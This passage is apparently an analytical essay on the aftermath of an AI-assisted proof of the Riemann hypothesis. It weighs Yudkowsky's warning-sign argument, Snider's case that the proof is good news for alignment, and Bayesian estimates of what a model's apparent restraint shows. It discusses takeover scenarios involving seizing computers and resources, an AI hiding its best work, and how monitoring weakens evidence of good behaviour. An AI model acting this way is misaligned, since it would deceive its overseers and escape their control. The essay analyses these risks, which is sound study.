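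Yudkowsky compared the news to a private company announcing that it had made "a million tons of 15% enriched uranium". Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. Nobody is about to die from the 15% material, but the company could use the same process to enrich it further. The comparison is stronger than it looks, because a plant that has reached 15% has already done nearly nine tenths of the work of reaching 90%, by the standard measure of enrichment effort.

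The comparison is also weaker because AI has no scale like the one for uranium enrichment. Engineers know exactly what separates uranium enriched to 15% from uranium enriched to 90%, and they know the same machines will get them there. No one can say what percentage a proof of the Riemann hypothesis corresponds to. Alpöge also supplied the early direction, so the proof shows what a very good mathematician and a model can do together, and the model alone may be some way behind.

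He also argued for treating this theorem differently from the hundreds that AI had already proved. Until November, a sceptic could say that AI was solving the famous problems that happened to suit it. If a company tries its model on a thousand open problems and announces the fifty it solves, those fifty may be unusually easy for machines, and we can learn little from the total about the other 950. A problem that people chose beforehand avoids this difficulty, because they didn't choose it for being easy for AI. The strength of this argument depends on whether people really did choose this problem beforehand.

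### Who named it, and when

About two years before the proof, when it still seemed a long way off, at least two people suggested that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could be dangerous. Häggström quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who said in 2024 that such an AI "is not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) reports that Yudkowsky named a solution as a dangerous threshold in a post of December 2024.

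But Yudkowsky also claims in his post that people had been naming the theorem for three decades, and that no other result had the same role. The older texts don't support that. In his own 2001 book and Bostrom's 2014 book, the Riemann hypothesis is just a task given to an AI, and almost any hard problem would do. The LessWrong entry groups the scenario with the subgoal stomp and the "Devil's Contract", in which a wish comes true in a way the wisher would hate. Both are ways a request can go wrong, and neither is about an AI's capabilities.

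The order of events is also different. In the old story, nobody is left by the time a proof exists, so the proof can't serve as a warning. Someone who knew only the story would have had no reason to expect a peaceful proof followed by a catastrophe.

There is some evidence that people used to name hard mathematics in general as a warning sign of an AI takeover. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, written two months before the proof, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that a takeover would come with plenty of warning. People would first see AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and then AIs solving major problems, "even the Clay Millennium Problems", and that would be the time to panic. By September 2026 he thought that both had happened. His account is a recollection,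 and it covers all the Millennium problems, one of which, Navier–Stokes, had already been solved.

Häggström remembered a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander as using the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate what a vastly scaled-up language model might do. When he checked, the example was P versus NP, another Millennium problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved, people could easily misremember it as the problem everyone had been watching.

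So the theorem was named in advance, though by fewer people and much later than Yudkowsky says. This slightly weakens his argument about selection, because if different people had picked out half a dozen problems between them, the first one or two to be solved could still be the ones that suited AI best. But half a dozen is far fewer than a thousand, and nobody had listed the Riemann hypothesis among the easy ones.

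A more awkward problem is the exception Yudkowsky made in 2021 for a "shallow" prover. If such a prover could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a proof would be a poor warning sign. There is reason to think it couldn't. In a March 2026 interview that Williams quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao explained that people prize problems like this one because mathematicians were fairly sure a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. The use of theta lifts in place of repeated zeros looks like a connection of that kind. Yudkowsky's 2026 argument is also mainly about the methods that produced the prover, which could be dangerous even if this prover isn't.

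### Whether the skill carries over

Häggström, a mathematician, thinks the upheaval in his subject is "small potatoes" compared with what it suggests about AI research. Models have improved enormously over the past year in mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and he thinks these skills have much in common with those needed for AI research. He expects that within months the best models will be able to start improving AI by themselves, with each generation helping to build a better one. He fears this could lead to a superintelligence that takes control of the world from humans.

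Some people avoided this conclusion by suggesting that a problem solved sooner than expected must have been easier than expected. Nate Soares, a longtime colleague of Yudkowsky's, conceded the point in a reply that Häggström quotes, but wrote that if even the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be easier than expected, perhaps finding "radically more efficient AI algos" will too. The reply works because expectations about both problems are based on the experience of people who found them hard.

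Those expectations were far off. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the hypothesis would be settled in 2035, down from the 2040s in July. Tao had suggested 2050 only a month earlier. Mowshowitz thinks the Metaculus figure somewhat overstates the error, since many forecasters don't keep their predictions up to date. Experienced forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute did somewhat better, giving a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

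After the proof, the writer Patrick McKenzie reported that prediction markets gave P versus NP a better than even chance of being resolved before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, although he thought 5% had been too low. The Riemann proof is good evidence that forecasts of AI's mathematical ability have been too cautious, but weaker evidence about when the next breakthrough will come.

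Williams, who recalls Bostrom's computronium story in his report on the proof, is less sure that the skill carries over. He offers two possibilities and doesn't choose between them. One is that AI is terrifyingly close to superintelligence. The other is that the intelligence that proved the theorem doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics "but struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast".

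Even if the more comfortable possibility is right, it offers little reassurance about AI research, which is largely mathematics and coding. Williams himself notes that proving the hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that makes models more capable. Planning a wedding is different because no program can score the plan. The couple find out whether it was good only once, on the day, and a model can't practise on ten thousand weddings. Yudkowsky limits his claim to things people can definitely test, so he and Williams could both be right.

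The scenario depends on seizing computers, which involves work on both sides of that line. Breaking into a server is abstract work with a definite test, because the intruder either gets in or doesn't. Keeping control of a data centre against owners who can cut the power is much more like the wedding. However, Mowshowitz (2026), writing a week later in *AI #197* about sudden advances in breaking encryption, warned against lists of what AI will and won't do, and said that AI would gain abilities "in ways you were not considering in advance".

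On 22 November, two senior people at Anthropic's competitors drew practical conclusions, the Korea Daily reported. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that even the atomic bomb was homework compared with the Riemann hypothesis. He thought AI still lacked practical know-how, the habits and unwritten knowledge that people build up in workplaces, and he urged the industry to spend the next year deliberately strengthening human agency. OpenAI's Pachocki warned that AI could speed up its own development and produce an avalanche of advances in the basic training of language models by 2027. He proposed that developers agree on a perplexity limit and promise not to cross it until people can better understand and monitor what AI does.

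Pachocki's choice of measure fits Yudkowsky's argument. He picked perplexity because the usual tests no longer distinguish the best models, but any number precise enough to serve as a limit is also precise enough for an AI to optimise. The newspaper's analysts suspected the two men of other motives, such as deflecting criticism, getting ahead of regulation, and holding back a rival that was getting a lot of attention. The analysts may be right, which is a reason to be careful about treating the two men's alarm as independent evidence, but their motives don't affect whether AI can improve AI.

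### Doubts about what the proof measures

Other critics questioned whether the proof deserved its reputation. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that definition, 17 million lines of uncommented code don't qualify. They also point out that mathematicians' proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, so a proof's value never depended on perfect rigour.

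This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but the theorem is still evidence of capability. The Riemann hypothesis is true, and a model did much of the work of proving it, whether or not it can explain how. If anything, the lack of understanding should worry people who hope to supervise such a model. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably their most difficult mental work. He compares it to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that human experts would not have played.

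Less than a week after the announcement, a fellow researcher told Häggström that AI was incapable of real creativity, because no AI had ever come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026) replies in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* that AI could hardly have met this standard yet, because an open problem takes many years to gain that much prestige and models have been doing independent research-level mathematics for less than one. He complains, as Aaronson had in September, that people are moving the goalposts. He has some right to complain, because at a seminar in September 2025 he had said, with caveats, that he would bet on AI to settle the hypothesis.

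The complaint about moving the goalposts also applies to anyone who announces after each advance that this was the dangerous one, so it matters that Sutherland and Yudkowsky wrote in 2024.

### Good news for alignment?

Snider, writing on LessWrong three days after the announcement, accepted that AI would soon make similar leaps in AI research but denied that this made disaster more likely. He was answering people who think that progress will now be very fast and that current methods of *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems want and do what people intend, will probably fail. He had seen this reaction often, and gave posts by Yudkowsky and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers as examples. Snider agrees about the speed, but says he is more confident that the gloom is overdone than he is about the rest of his post.

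His first point is that models became superhuman researchers before they had broad autonomy in the real world. He calls this order luck, because the companies were training for both. He also argues that there has been no "sharp left turn", a feared event in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour doesn't. Claude went from "a nice, but dim guy in a chatroom" to a superhuman mathematician, and in his view it is still trustworthy enough to leave alone on a computer for weeks.

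Snider argues that an AI that wanted to hold back its best work could have done so at no risk, and that Claude didn't. He doubts that Alpöge would have noticed anything wrong if Claude had said that the hypothesis was beyond it or had steered Alpöge towards an easier problem. Claude could even have discouraged Alpöge honestly, since Mowshowitz reports that when someone asked it for the chance that an effort like Alpöge's would succeed within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and said that any figure above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated.

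Staying on task has drawbacks as well as benefits, as OpenAI's very persistent agents showed in July. Snider admires persistence combined with restraint, but he has much better evidence of Claude's persistence than of its restraint. He infers its restraint from the absence of news to the contrary. He expects that the security measures introduced after July would have stopped Claude if it had tried to hack Harvard's mathematics department in search of someone else's solution.

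Snider concludes that people may be able to hand AI safety research to AI. He thinks the proof is evidence of a period in which an AI is clever enough to do the research and still safe, contrary to the usual objection that any AI clever enough to do it is too dangerous to trust with it. A model that can work through 175,000 files of Lean might also be able to find out what the billions of features inside a language model do (features are the internal patterns that researchers try to match to concepts).

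One of the two readers who replied, jonathanbreitg, asked what Snider meant by "broad real-world autonomy" and how research differed from it, apart from not involving a robot. The question is fair, because a model that runs commands for weeks on a networked computer already has a good deal of autonomy. The order in which research ability and autonomy arrived looks lucky only if autonomy means something more, such as running a business or a factory.

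The other, who writes as Random Developer, doubted that automated safety research would have anything to find. He suspects that only a weak kind of alignment exists, and that it will fail the first time a superintelligence is strongly motivated to break it. He imagines people building a superhuman safety researcher that tells them alignment, in the sense they need, "isn't even a thing". They would tell it to try harder, and it would do its best. He admits that his reasons don't amount to an argument.

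He says the disagreement depends on how hard alignment is. The proof is excellent news if alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, but if a lasting solution is much harder or doesn't exist, people have gained a tool that can work nonstop on making AI more powerful and are no closer to making it safe. He thinks the case for a pause is already more than strong enough.

Yudkowsky's phrase about things you can definitely test suggests another reason for doubt, which applies even if a solution exists. Alignment has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. People can test a safety method only on today's models, but it has to work on future ones. If AI improves fastest where tests are definite, it will get better at building AI sooner than at making AI safe. Snider's comparison with interpretability is most convincing for the parts of that work with checkable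 answers, such as predicting how a model's output will change when researchers switch off a particular feature.

Snider's argument is about what kind of agent Claude is, so it bears mainly on the conditional argument and the warning. He accepts the theorem as a mark of capability, and very little of his argument bears on that point.

### How much a quiet run can show

How much Claude's apparent good behaviour should reassure people depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that a pessimist expects a model to seek resources in 80% of long mathematical projects like Alpöge's, and an optimist expects it in 5%. The pessimist then gives a 20% chance that the model won't seek resources in a given project, and the optimist gives 95%. If it doesn't, the result favours the optimist's view by 95 to 20, or nearly five to one.

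Someone who began undecided between the two should now be about 83% confident in the optimist. Someone who began 90% confident in the pessimist should drop to about 65%, a big change for one project. A project in which the model did seek resources would favour the pessimist by 80 to 5, or sixteen to one, so it would take about two clean projects to offset it.

But this assumes that the pessimist expected a seizure in this case. A pessimist who thinks that monitors would catch any attempt, and that the model has worked this out, also expects restraint, perhaps in 95% of projects. A project without a seizure then favours neither side. This is a problem for Snider, who says that the new security measures would have stopped Claude. The better those measures are, the less we can learn from Claude's restraint about what it would do without them.

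Projects that end in a proof also test the catastrophe argument least, because their budgets were enough. Suppose a pessimist expects resource-seeking in 80% of projects that get stuck but in only 10% of those making steady progress, while an optimist expects 5% in both. A project that made steady progress without resource-seeking then favours the optimist by only 95 to 90. The successful projects are the ones people hear about.

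Finally, the public's only evidence is the absence of reports. The table keeps the original figures of 80% and 5% and varies the chance that an incident would have become public by now.

| Chance that an incident would be public | Pessimist's chance of hearing nothing | Optimist's chance of hearing nothing | How far silence favours the optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 95% | 4.75 to 1 |
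| 50% | 60% | 97.5% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 25% | 80% | 98.8% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 10% | 92% | 99.5% | 1.1 to 1 |

Anthropic has reported embarrassing incidents before, so the chance that it would have reported one by now is probably well above 10%. But some of those incidents took months to find, and Alpöge finished only in mid-November. If the chance is 25%, the lack of a report is very weak evidence that nothing happened.

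By the same arithmetic, humanity's survival so far is only weak evidence about the risk from AI. Mowshowitz headed one part of his post on the proof "Being Alive Should Not Much Reassure You". The next day, in *AI #196*, he gave thanks that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed" (Mowshowitz, 2026). The two remarks are consistent, since people can welcome survival without learning much from it. Suppose one person had estimated a 2% chance that AI would destroy humanity by the time it proved the Riemann hypothesis, and another had estimated one in 10,000. The first gave survival a 98% chance and the second 99.99%, so survival favours the second estimate by about 1.02 to 1.

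Survival is strong evidence only against someone who treated the story as a near-certain forecast. If a person had put the chance of catastrophe at 95%, survival would favour the sceptic's view over theirs by twenty to one. Yudkowsky's canary comparison doesn't imply such a forecast, because a canary's death is meant to warn miners while they are still alive.
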